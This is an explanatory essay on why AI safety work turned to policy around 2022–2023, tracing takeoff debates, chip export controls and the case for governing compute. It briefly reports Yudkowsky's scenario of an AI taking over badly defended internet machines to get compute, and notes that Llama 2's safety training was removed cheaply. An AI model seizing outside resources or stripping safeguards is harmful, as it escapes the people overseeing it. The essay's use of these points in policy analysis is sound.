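# Compute governance and the turn to AI policy: did usable levers or extra time make policy work worthwhile?

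## What changed in AI safety strategy, and what are the two explanations?

Compute governance means using control over computing power, or knowledge of who has it, to pursue policy aims for artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" covers both the computing power used to train or run AI systems and the hardware that supplies it. The idea became more popular around 2022 and 2023, when many people who worried about the risks of advanced AI shifted their efforts to government policy. One explanation for this shift is that AI progress had come to look gradual enough for governments to respond to it. Another is that a usable policy tool had become available, because the chips behind advanced AI come from a few firms and governments can count, track and withhold them.

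The people who turned to policy mostly worked in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. For years the field focused on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the aims that people intend. Policy was a much lower priority because of expectations about how much hardware advanced AI would need and how quickly it would improve.

Developers train a modern AI model by having chips process large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. One complete round of this is a training run, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train, and that models like GPT-4 took roughly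 a hundred times as much. It also reports that the compute used to train leading systems had grown by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People have long disagreed about how long it would last, and the terms they use have changed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Most later writers dropped the middle category. The entry *AI Takeoff* on the discussion site LessWrong, for instance, uses "hard" for a fast takeoff and includes those that take months. In what is now the settled usage, a fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years and has visible effects along the way. A takeoff is local if one project pulls far ahead of the rest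 of the world. Timelines, by contrast, are estimates of how long it will be until takeoff begins.

### The older view

The best-known case for a fast and local takeoff came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on alignment. His essay *Hard Takeoff* (2008) starts from the feedback that arises when an AI improves itself. If human researchers of fixed ability improve an AI at a steady rate *m*, its ability after a time *t* is *y = mt*, which grows linearly. If the AI does the improving, the rate depends on the ability it already has, so *dy/dt = my*, and ability grows exponentially, as *e* to the power *mt*, much as an investment in bonds grows when the interest is reinvested instead of spent.

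Yudkowsky thought that a real system with this kind of loop would either stall or explode. It would improve at a pace humans could follow only if its diminishing returns had just the right strength, which seemed unlikely. One reader objected that *m* can take any value, so the equation can't distinguish a takeoff lasting days from one lasting decades. Yudkowsky's prediction was qualitative, and he wrote that no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff in numbers.

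Hardware hardly seemed a constraint. The essay suggests that a correctly programmed "midsize computer cluster" could do high-grade thinking much faster than a human, and that an AI short of computing power could rent more or take over badly defended machines on the internet. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky used a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement", to sum up the picture, in which a small team has a few deep insights, works on them out of sight for a while, and ends up with a program that can rewrite itself.

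A government facing this has no time to act. Under a fast takeoff, Bostrom wrote, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", and the outcome depends entirely on preparations already in place. The government also can't identify the dangerous project, which looks like any other small group of programmers with ordinary computers. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who still holds much of the older view, develops this second point in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects a new kind of AI, closer to the way the brain learns, that could reach human level after training on something like a single gaming graphics card. Tens of thousands of actors around the world could build it, so knowing where every giant data centre was and what each was running would help a government only slightly.

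The two problems are separable, and a 2008 exchange shows how much the second one mattered. In *What I Think If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that the argument did not depend on a takeoff of one week and would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. The economist Robin Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world would have the second year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that the takeoff would still be local, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. A government could act within two years if it knew that it needed to and where, so the pessimism about governments rested on secrecy and small scale at least as much as on speed.

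### How gradual takeoff became the common expectation

Hanson had always doubted that a single project could outgrow everyone else, and the posts he exchanged with Yudkowsky and colleagues on the question in 2008 were later collected in a book. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, raised a similar doubt in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff. Bostrom had argued that growth would become explosive after a "crossover", the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Grace used Google as an example to ask what reaching that point would take. Suppose that Google makes its search 10% faster, and that its staff spend about half a percent of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast as the last. Many organisations have this kind of feedback without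 growing explosively. To take over the world, a project would have to rival the whole outside world as a source of useful inputs to its work, and Grace found little in the chapter to suggest that one would.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave the most cited version of the gradual view. He expected weaker AI systems to transform the economy before the strongest ones existed, and proposed a test: takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only compared with the takeoff Yudkowsky expected, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long.

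Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then provided a concrete example of gradual progress. Their performance on the training task improves predictably with the size of the training run, so developers got better models largely by buying more chips, and they released these models to the public one after another. By 2025 Byrnes, writing as a dissenter, guessed that more than 95% of the people working on alignment, safety and governance saw language models on a smooth, continuous path to superintelligence. His figure is an impression, not a survey result, and a continuous path can still be steep, but the guess does indicate how far opinion had moved.

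### The turn to policy

Some policy work predates the turn. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020; first version 2016) set out what policy for superintelligence should aim at. In 2017 Dafoe, a political scientist, told a conference in Boston that designing and enacting global AI policy would take a great deal of work. A few people had even proposed regulating chip factories. But only a minority pursued such ideas, and the more direct forms of intervention had a poor reputation. In December 2022 Grace reported in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about extinction from AI had historically dismissed the idea of actively slowing its progress. By Grace's account, they thought they might design a godlike, perfectly good machine, but considered it delusional to think they could coordinate large numbers of people. Grace noted that opinion had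 recently begun to shift, and listed eleven ways to slow AI down, including reducing the supply of compute by regulating production and trade.

The US government had by then started to do something of the sort for its own reasons. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The following year brought a run of public events:

- In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in the training of the largest models.
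- In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.
- In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that dealt with several of the field's concerns.
- In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

MIRI's change of strategy is perhaps the most telling, since the older view came from MIRI. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that during 2023 the institute had made policy its top priority, ahead of communications and research. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explains that the institute had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements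 between governments.

### Time or levers

The explanation from extra time reverses the first half of the older view. If AI improves in public over years, officials can learn what the dangers are and legislate before the worst of them arrive. Matthew Barnett argued along these lines in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), written days after the executive order. He thought the field had long assumed an "inattentive humanity", which made sense only if AI stayed hidden and harmless until the end. If capabilities rose noticeably instead, researchers could demonstrate failures on real systems, and regulators could tighten the rules as the evidence came in. Barnett therefore expected substantial regulation whatever the safety community did, and urged the community to work on the quality of the rules.

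The usable-levers explanation is that policy work became worthwhile because governments had levers, meaning specific tools for changing what AI developers do. A legislature needs a lever to restrain a developer however long takeoff lasts, and software is too easy to copy to provide one. Heim and colleagues argue for compute governance because training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which nobody can acquire or use without being noticed. Their argument is about what governments can do, and they make no forecast of how long takeoff will last.

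Public attention is a third possible explanation. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, exposed voters and politicians to capable AI, and both Bourgon and Barnett credit language models with opening up the political discussion. That attention could have made policy work more valuable even if nobody had revised a forecast or found a lever.

The two explanations, extra time and usable levers, are hard to separate because the same discovery supports both: AI's ability grows with compute. If better AI requires ever larger training runs, progress depends on building data centres, which tends to make it gradual. Those data centres also make AI easier to control, because they are conspicuous and depend on chips that few firms can make. In principle, though, governments could have time without levers, or levers without time. A slow takeoff on ordinary computers would give them years to act but very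 little to control. If takeoff were fast and happened inside a few enormous data centres, they could control those but would have hardly any time to do so.

### Two kinds of extra time

"More time" can mean more years before takeoff begins (longer timelines) or more years between its beginning and its end (a slower takeoff). For a given end date, a slower takeoff means that AI begins to transform the world sooner. Suppose that someone in 2023 expected AI to be far beyond human ability by 2040. If takeoff lasts a month, nearly all of those seventeen years come before it. If it lasts six years, it begins in 2034, and only eleven years come before it.

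In the years before takeoff, governments can prepare by training specialists, passing framework laws and setting up agencies. According to *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, they would also have longer to adopt AI tools that could improve their decisions. But they must do most of this without having seen the systems they are preparing for, which they can observe only once takeoff begins. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs a position associated with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it is worth giving up some time before takeoff to gain some during it. Even a takeoff of several years may feel short to a legislature, though. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the problems would arrive much faster than human institutions are designed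 to handle, with no room for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

The distinction between the length of takeoff and the time before it matters because the two seem to have changed in opposite directions during the turn to policy. Progress in language models made gradual takeoff the usual expectation, but it also led many people to believe that powerful AI was closer than they had thought. MIRI turned to governments while believing that time was running out. If extra time explains the turn, it has to be the time added by a longer takeoff, since the time before takeoff appeared to be shrinking.

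## When did people notice that AI hardware could be controlled?

Governments restricted trade in computers long before anyone proposed to restrict AI. The United States limited exports of supercomputers during the Cold War and then relaxed the limits, a change that Arquilla (1996), in *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive*, described as a turn towards letting the technology spread widely. Export controls on computers were therefore decades old by 2022, so if policy work became worthwhile because a new tool became available, something other than the legal instrument must have been new.

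### Arms control without a chokepoint

The first people to compare AI with nuclear weapons drew a discouraging lesson from hardware. Several authors had wanted regulation to slow AI down, which would leave more time to make it safe. Their opponents replied that competition between countries would defeat any such rule, and some pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Shulman, a researcher at the institute that later became MIRI, asked how far the nuclear comparison holds.

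Shulman and Armstrong (2011) thought countries had more to gain from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, mostly several years apart, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the American programme and Britain had taken part in it. If advanced AI greatly sped up research, a lead of even a few months could leave the followers many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm them safely. A race would also tempt countries to trade safety for speed, because the winner would get most of the benefit while everyone shared the risk of an accident.

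They also thought an agreement would be harder to check. Inspectors can look for the rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment that a bomb requires, but AI research needs "only skilled researchers and computing hardware", so inspectors would have to watch scientists and computers throughout every participating state. Punishment would also be harder, because a country that secretly used AI to build ever better AI might become strong enough to withstand any sanctions.

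In this argument, hardware is something every country already has in quantity. That was a reasonable assumption in 2011. In 2012, AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the current AI boom, was trained on two gaming graphics cards.

### From computers to chip factories

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2012), in *Slowing Moore's Law*, compared AI with nuclear weapons too, but looked one step further back in the supply chain. Computers are everywhere, while factories that can make the best chips are rare. Moore's law is the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, and Gwern's argument about it runs as follows:

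1. Brain emulation, which means running a detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer, would take enormous computing power.
2. Computers will become powerful enough only if Moore's law continues.
3. Moore's law depends on large-scale production of cheap processors in ever more advanced factories.
4. Those factories are very expensive, and governments have the means to shut them down.

It follows that governments could delay brain emulation by regulating chip factories worldwide.

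Gwern's argument was about emulation, and Gwern expected it to apply less well to other kinds of AI. Estimates of the computing power an emulation would need ran from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations per second. The fastest supercomputers would reach the lowest estimate in 2019 and the highest in 2111. AI designed from scratch might need far less, because good algorithms could make up for weak hardware, so slower chips would make emulations less likely to come first. Gwern asked only whether chip progress could be slowed, did not argue that slowing it would be good, and warned that slower economic growth leads to deaths.

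The evidence on the factories was stronger. Twenty manufacturers could make chips at the older 130-nanometre scale, but only five could make them at 22 or 20 nanometres, then the most advanced. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $3 billion in 2007, and by 2012 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was spending more than $9 billion on one. Gwern thought the price might pass $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s, more than three times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

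One objection is that regulation would push chip production into many small factories that are harder to find. Gwern replied that this would still give regulators what they want. Chipmakers improve and cut their costs as they produce more, he argued, so splitting up production would raise prices and slow progress.

Two accidents served as evidence that the industry is fragile. In December 2010, a 0.07-second power interruption at one Toshiba factory cut world production of flash memory for the quarter by 7.5%. In October 2011, floods struck an area of Thailand with a quarter of the world's hard drive manufacturing capacity. The price of storage, which had been halving every year, then roughly doubled.

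One reader objected that a temporary shortage reveals little about long-run progress. The reader argued that research had continued during the floods, that investors would pay for new factories, and that there was no reason yet to expect prices in 2013 to be above the old trend. Gwern kept checking prices, and the reader turned out to be wrong about them. At the old rate of progress, a dollar would have bought about 79 gigabytes by August 2014, even starting from the inflated price after the floods, but it bought 33. The floods may not be the main reason. Hard drive makers had also merged until only three were left, and Gwern thought weaker competition explained part of the slowdown.

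Gwern ruled out sabotage by small groups because chip factories are large, isolated and easy to defend against anything less than an army, and because terrorists rarely achieve their aims. Some readers still took the essay for a defence of terrorism, so Gwern rewrote the opening to make clear that it was not. The episode helps explain why direct intervention had a poor reputation in the field.

### The argument from nuclear non-proliferation

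Other readers doubted that governments would ever agree to stop improving chips, because a country that continued while the rest stopped would gain an economic and military advantage. Most attempts to limit carbon emissions had failed because of a similar temptation.

Gwern answered with the history of nuclear weapons. Early in the nuclear age, most people expected the bomb to spread to one country after another. Sixty-seven years after Hiroshima, only eight countries had it, by Gwern's count, and several others had given up their weapons or programmes. Gwern also argued that sustaining Moore's law in defiance of the rest of the world would be much harder than building a simple bomb, because each generation of chips has to improve on the last. Gwern compared this to North Korea having to double the power of its bombs every eighteen months.

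A reader pointed out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty placed no controls on the five countries that already made nuclear weapons. Those countries had an interest in stopping others from making them and were together strong enough to do it, whereas an agreement to end Moore's law would hurt every country that signed it. This is a serious problem for any plan to slow chip progress worldwide. It matters less if the countries that lead in chips want only to keep the best ones from a rival, as the United States did in October 2022.

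Gwern wasn't hopeful about the politics either. Gwern was almost certain that no country would ever bomb a chip factory to delay AI, because the United States had not attacked the Soviet nuclear programme while it alone had the bomb, even though the case for that attack was clearer. China was another obstacle. The designer of its Loongson processor expected to catch up with Intel by about 2031, and Gwern thought it very unlikely that a government committed to economic growth would join an agreement to hold chips back.

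A note in the essay quotes a proposal that Gwern came across only after writing the essay. Berglas had suggested a ban on building faster processors to "starve any Artificial Intelligence of computing power". Berglas also drew a comparison with nuclear weapons. A bomb is fairly easy to make with plutonium or enriched uranium, but making the fuel is very hard. Similarly, a small team of programmers anywhere might finish an AI, but they couldn't build its chips in a garage. By 2012, at least two people had described control over chips as a way to delay AI, though Gwern doubted that governments would try it and Berglas later concluded that nobody could restrict hardware effectively.

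### Evidence that AI needs compute

The first step of Gwern's argument was the weakest when applied to AI in general, because nobody knew how much computing power advanced AI would need. The evidence on that question came from neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers had worked out the basics in the 1950s, but computers were too slow for the networks to do much.

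Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, explained how that changed. In a yearly contest to recognise objects in photographs, every team in 2010 and 2011 used older methods and got at least a quarter of its answers wrong. In 2012, AlexNet became the first neural network in the contest and the first entry to get less than a quarter wrong. It could draw on 14 million labelled images and on graphics processors, chips built for images and games that work on many parts of a calculation at once. Hwang argued that the images alone would not have been enough, because neural networks could not have performed so well on the computers of an earlier decade.

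Writers on policy had mostly treated computing power as background. A 2016 White House report named more powerful computers as one of three causes of recent progress but said little more about them. Hwang thought that it also mattered who made the chips and where. Chips pass through a complicated international supply chain that governments already regarded as a matter of national security, so trade policy could directly affect AI hardware. Hwang described hardware as a possible "lever for policy action". AI chips were also becoming more specialised, giving up flexibility for speed, and rules are easier to write for specialised chips than for those found in ordinary office computers.

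OpenAI's May 2018 analysis, *AI and Compute*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every three to four months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. At the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown less than tenfold. Most of the growth therefore came from developers using more chips and running them for longer. A developer that wanted to keep up would have to buy enough chips that others could notice.

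The analysis measured how much compute the leading developers had chosen to use, which did not prove that advanced AI needs that much. A cleverer team might have got similar results with less. But computing power had become something researchers could count, and Allan Dafoe's research agenda for AI governance, published at Oxford the same year, included it among the inputs to AI for researchers to study.

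### The idea reaches Washington

In 2018 Congress passed a law that told the Department of Commerce to consider export controls on emerging technologies, and that November the department announced that AI was one of the technologies it was considering. It then needed to know which parts of AI a government could usefully control.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University, opened in early 2019 and soon began studying the question. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was also one of the main funders of AI safety research, provided its founding grant of $55 million. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise it. In its interim report of November 2019, the commission recommended that the government keep using export controls to protect American and allied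 advantages in AI hardware, especially in chipmaking equipment.

In February 2020, CSET published *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020). It considered software, data, chips and chipmaking equipment, and recommended strict new controls only on the equipment. Carrick Flynn had earlier written about policy for superintelligence with Bostrom and Dafoe, but this brief was about China, national security and human rights.

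General-purpose AI software was a poor target for controls because it had already spread. The most popular software for building AI systems, such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, was free for anyone to download, and many of the underlying methods were decades old. The companies that wrote it had no reason to help a government stop people from copying it. They wanted it copied, because outside programmers improved it for free and new employees arrived already knowing how to use it. Controls would mostly have hurt American researchers, whom Flynn compared to people mailing encyclopedias to one another while the rest of the world used Wikipedia.

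A broad export rule could also have barred many immigrants in Silicon Valley from working in their own field. Under American law, sharing controlled technical information with a foreign citizen counts as an export even if the information never leaves the country, and more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants. It could have damaged the government's relations with AI researchers too, which were already strained. Google, for example, had withdrawn from Project Maven, a military AI project.

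Flynn thought the government should control software and data for specific sensitive purposes, such as surveillance or weapons, but that existing rules already covered them. Enforcement was also easier for such products, because a company that spends heavily on a specialised product and sells it at a high price has its own reasons to prevent piracy.

Chipmaking equipment was far more promising. According to the figures in the brief, which came from a US trade report of 2016, firms in a few democratic countries had almost the entire market:

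| Country | Share of the market for chipmaking equipment |
|---|---|
| United States | 47% |
| Japan | 30% |
| Netherlands | 17% |
| South Korea | under 3% |
| Germany | under 3% |

Even scarcer were the most advanced lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print circuit patterns on silicon with light. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, made them. It produced just a few dozen a year, at about $116 million each, and could not keep up with demand. The machines are so large, rare and expensive that they are difficult to steal or smuggle. They are also difficult to copy because they are the product of decades of experience and billions of dollars of research.

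Controls on equipment were not new either, and the brief recommended tightening an existing rule. An agreement between 42 countries already covered it, though governments usually granted licences for machines a generation or two behind the best. Flynn noted that these limits had not led China to build much of an equipment industry of its own, probably because doing so was too hard and too expensive.

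### Why Flynn wanted to control equipment before chips

Flynn opposed broad new controls on the chips themselves, at least for now. If China could no longer buy chips but could still buy the machines to make them, it would have a strong reason to build its own factories, and the United States and its allies would lose their advantage. If they restricted sales of the machines first, China would stay dependent on foreign chips. They could then keep selling it chips and refuse only the worrying customers and uses.

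Flynn's example was the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. By Flynn's account, export controls stopped Intel from supplying its Xeon processors for the machine, so China used a Chinese-designed processor instead. Less than a year and a half later, the TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world, and remained so for two years. The controls had given Chinese chip designers valuable experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that would otherwise have gone to Intel.

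The example gives Flynn's argument some support but doesn't prove it. It shows that equipment is the right thing to control only if China made the replacement chips with imported machines, which Flynn raised only as a possibility. He could not confirm which company had made the chips. One source named SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, which had imported much of its equipment from the United States under a special arrangement that avoided the usual licence reviews. The TaihuLight was also a single prestige project that the state was determined to finish, and supplying a whole industry with competitive chips is a much larger task.

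China was also trying to replace foreign chips. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* describes "unprecedented subsidies" for Chinese chip designers and factories. These had given the country its own chip production, though it was several generations behind the best. A ban on chips could speed up that effort, but China would continue it without one. This weakens Flynn's reason for leaving chips alone and strengthens the case for controlling equipment.

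### Ten tools, ranked

By March 2021 researchers had a broader view of the US government's options. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford, reviewed ten tools that the government could use to influence AI under existing law. It ranked them by how likely the government was to use each one on AI for national security reasons. It counted the hardware that AI runs on as an AI technology, so it treated rules about chips as rules about AI.

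| Rank | Tool | What the government can do with it | Prospects in March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal research funding | Commission projects and award grants | Already in use, more likely |
| 2 | Foreign investment restrictions | Limit foreign investment in US companies | Already in use, more likely |
| 3 | Export controls | Limit sales of particular technologies abroad | Already in use, more likely |
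| 4 | Visa vetting | Award fewer visas to students and workers in key industries | In limited use, more plausible |
| 5 | Expanded visa pathways | Award more visas to workers in key industries | Major reform unlikely |
| 6 | Secrecy orders | Keep the contents of patent applications secret | Perhaps in use in isolated cases |
| 7 | Prepublication screening | Ask researchers to submit papers for a security check | Unlikely without a substantial rise in security concern |
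| 8 | Defense Production Act | Require companies to supply goods and services for national defence | Unlikely without a substantial rise in security concern |
| 9 | Antitrust enforcement | Constrain companies with great market power | Unlikely for security reasons |
| 10 | "Born secret" doctrine | Classify all information about a technology from the start | Very unlikely without a substantial rise in security concern |

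The government had already used each of the top three on hardware. It was funding chip research, although its $1.5 billion a year was small next to the $38.7 billion the American chip industry spent. Presidents had blocked several Chinese attempts to buy American chipmakers, and export controls already applied to many parts of the chip supply chain.

Tools that restrict information looked poorly suited to AI. Many dated from the Cold War, when governments led research in fields such as nuclear physics and could keep it secret. But private companies led AI research, and its findings appeared online almost immediately. A secrecy order, for instance, covers only what is in a patent application, and the same idea may already be public by the time an official reads the application.

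The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to require companies to supply what national defence needs. Fischer and colleagues found it "difficult to imagine" why or how the government would apply the act to AI, though they thought it might one day use the act to prioritise orders for specialised chips. In October 2023 President Biden used the act to make developers report their largest training runs. The ranking was a subjective judgement about conditions in 2021, and it left room for such a use if concern about security rose.

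### What was new by early 2022

The idea of slowing AI by controlling chips was at least ten years old by then, and governments had been restricting exports of computers and chipmaking equipment for even longer. But a few years earlier, before two things changed, it would have been hard to persuade an official that such controls mattered for AI.

It had become much clearer that the best AI needs huge amounts of compute. Even Flynn's brief did not rely on this. It described AI systems as single-purpose tools and treated specialised data, mostly labelled by people, as their essential input. A few months later OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model trained mainly on ordinary text from the internet. It could attempt many tasks after seeing only a few examples of each, and OpenAI had achieved this largely by making the model and its training run bigger. Control over chips now looked like control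 over the most capable AI in general, whereas in 2012 Gwern had expected chips to matter most for brain emulation.

Researchers had also worked out which firms and countries a government would need. Gwern had pointed to the chip factories, and thought that slowing them would take a worldwide agreement that China was unlikely to join. Flynn pointed to the firms that supply the factories with equipment. By Flynn's figures, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together had 94% of that market, so three friendly governments could largely keep advanced chipmaking from a rival without China's consent. Doing so would not necessarily slow AI in their own countries.

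Few people knew about any of this before 2022, and many of them knew one another. Dafoe and Jade Leung co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* with Fischer and others. Fischer and colleagues thanked Flynn and Matheny for their help, and Flynn had earlier thanked Matheny and Leung. Some of these people had come to policy from the study of advanced AI and its risks, and the foundation behind CSET also paid for AI safety research. The lever was therefore partly a result of earlier policy work, which complicates the claim that people turned to policy because a lever had appeared. It was also still unclear whether anyone would use it. By March 2021 the Commerce Department had placed new controls on only a handful of emerging technologies, and Fischer and colleagues could not tell whether it would add more for AI and chips.

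## Why are AI chips easier to control than software or data?

Software spreads too easily for export controls to contain it, as Flynn argued in 2020. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compared the main inputs to AI and concluded that compute is the easiest for a government to control. In a summary of the study, Heim and colleagues noted that several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI and said it was healthy to be suspicious for that reason. But much of the argument can be checked, because it rests on who makes AI chips and what the chips physically need.

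### From lithography machine to AI developer

The chip supply chain starts with lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon discs called wafers. ASML is still the only company that makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Some people think factories could make high-end chips without these advanced machines, but much less efficiently.

TSMC runs most of the factories that make advanced chips to other firms' designs. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) includes simple chips in TSMC's share of revenue, so the company's share of advanced chips is probably higher. In 2020 it had about 90% of contract production at 10 nanometres and below. Intel and Samsung compete with it at the newest scale. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), both had 2-nanometre chips on the market early in 2026, before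 TSMC did, though these were processors for laptops and phones.

An AI chip can work only as fast as data reaches it, so it sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix's share of the market for this memory fell from 64% to 50% in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), but the business went to Samsung, an existing supplier. The processor and memory then have to go into a single package. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use TSMC's process for this, and IDC (2026) reported that TSMC had raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month.

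The number of serious chip designers has grown. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, a figure that leaves out the chips Google designs for itself. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* includes them, and shows that Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the AI computing power shipped at the end of 2025. Google's chips are gaining ground. The amount of computing power they supplied doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its chips, has also started shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

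Most AI chips end up with five American companies. Four of them rent out computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing power they use, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) explains. The table gives computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. The table's last row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

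| Stage | Serious suppliers | Latest shares |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | 1 | ASML 100% |
| Chip factories | 3 at the leading edge, plus SMIC in China | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% of all contract chipmaking revenue (mid-2026) |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (mid-2026) |
| Advanced packaging | 1 main supplier | TSMC serves all four leading American designers |
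| Chip design | 5 | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 21.6%, AMD 5.0%, Amazon 4.9%, Huawei 2.9% of the computing power these five shipped (end of 2025) |
| Ownership and cloud | 5 | Google about 25%; Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together 71% (end of 2025) |
| Leading AI developers | 5 | OpenAI 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million, SpaceXAI 0.6 million (end of 2025) |

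Control over AI chips depends on the stages of production with the fewest suppliers. Adding more chip designers does little to weaken that control, because nearly all of them need TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and memory from one of three firms. But those stages are mostly in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, so the United States needs its allies' help to control the whole supply chain.

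How much compute a rule covers also depends on whether it applies to AI developers or to the owners of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A rule for the five biggest owners would cover about 70%.

### Compute, data and algorithms compared

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable, because large AI projects are hard to hide. It is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. It is quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. They rated the other inputs on the same properties, along with the finished model:

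| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it needs a large building and permits. A dataset or an algorithm fits on a few drives and can be used without any outward sign. But a satellite photograph of a data centre can't show what the machines inside are doing, and most large data centres hold ordinary computers. An owner could also build a data centre underground, although nobody is known to have done this with an AI supercomputer.

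It is easier to keep people from using AI chips than software or data because software and data can be copied. A chip that is busy with one job can't do another, and its owner can disconnect a user at any time. Copying a file takes nothing away from whoever already has it. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Data and algorithms are easier to withhold before they are published, and developers have become more secretive. OpenAI disclosed much more about GPT-2 in 2019 than about GPT-4 in 2023. But trade secrets give control to the companies that keep them rather than to the government.

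Officials can also measure computing power by counting chips and multiplying by the number of operations each one performs. A dataset's size is a poor guide to its quality, and researchers can measure how much compute a better algorithm saves only once they have the algorithm. Data and algorithms also have many suppliers, since anyone can collect text from the internet and many firms and universities develop new algorithms.

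Controls on compute work best before a dangerous model exists, because a trained model is harder to control. Training a leading model takes a huge cluster, but running one copy may take only a few dozen chips, and a thief or a public release can put copies anywhere. Changing a model can take even less hardware. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download, with a single graphics processor at a cost of $200.

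These ratings are Sastry and colleagues' judgements, not measurements. They also admit that focusing on deep learning, the approach behind today's leading models, biases the comparison in compute's favour because deep learning uses so much of it.

### How visible is a large training run?

Several legal thresholds are set at 10²⁶ FLOP, which we can use as the size of an example training run. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so we assume that they achieve 40% of that rate in such a run.

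1. Each chip does 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.
2. The run takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.
3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 2.9 million chip-days.
4. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 29,000 chips.

The chips alone would cost about $725 million at $25,000 each, the price in Epoch AI's data. Renting them would cost roughly $390 million at about $5.60 an hour per H100, the rate Sastry and colleagues use. They put the rental cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run at no less than $100 million, but they calculated that figure for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the size.

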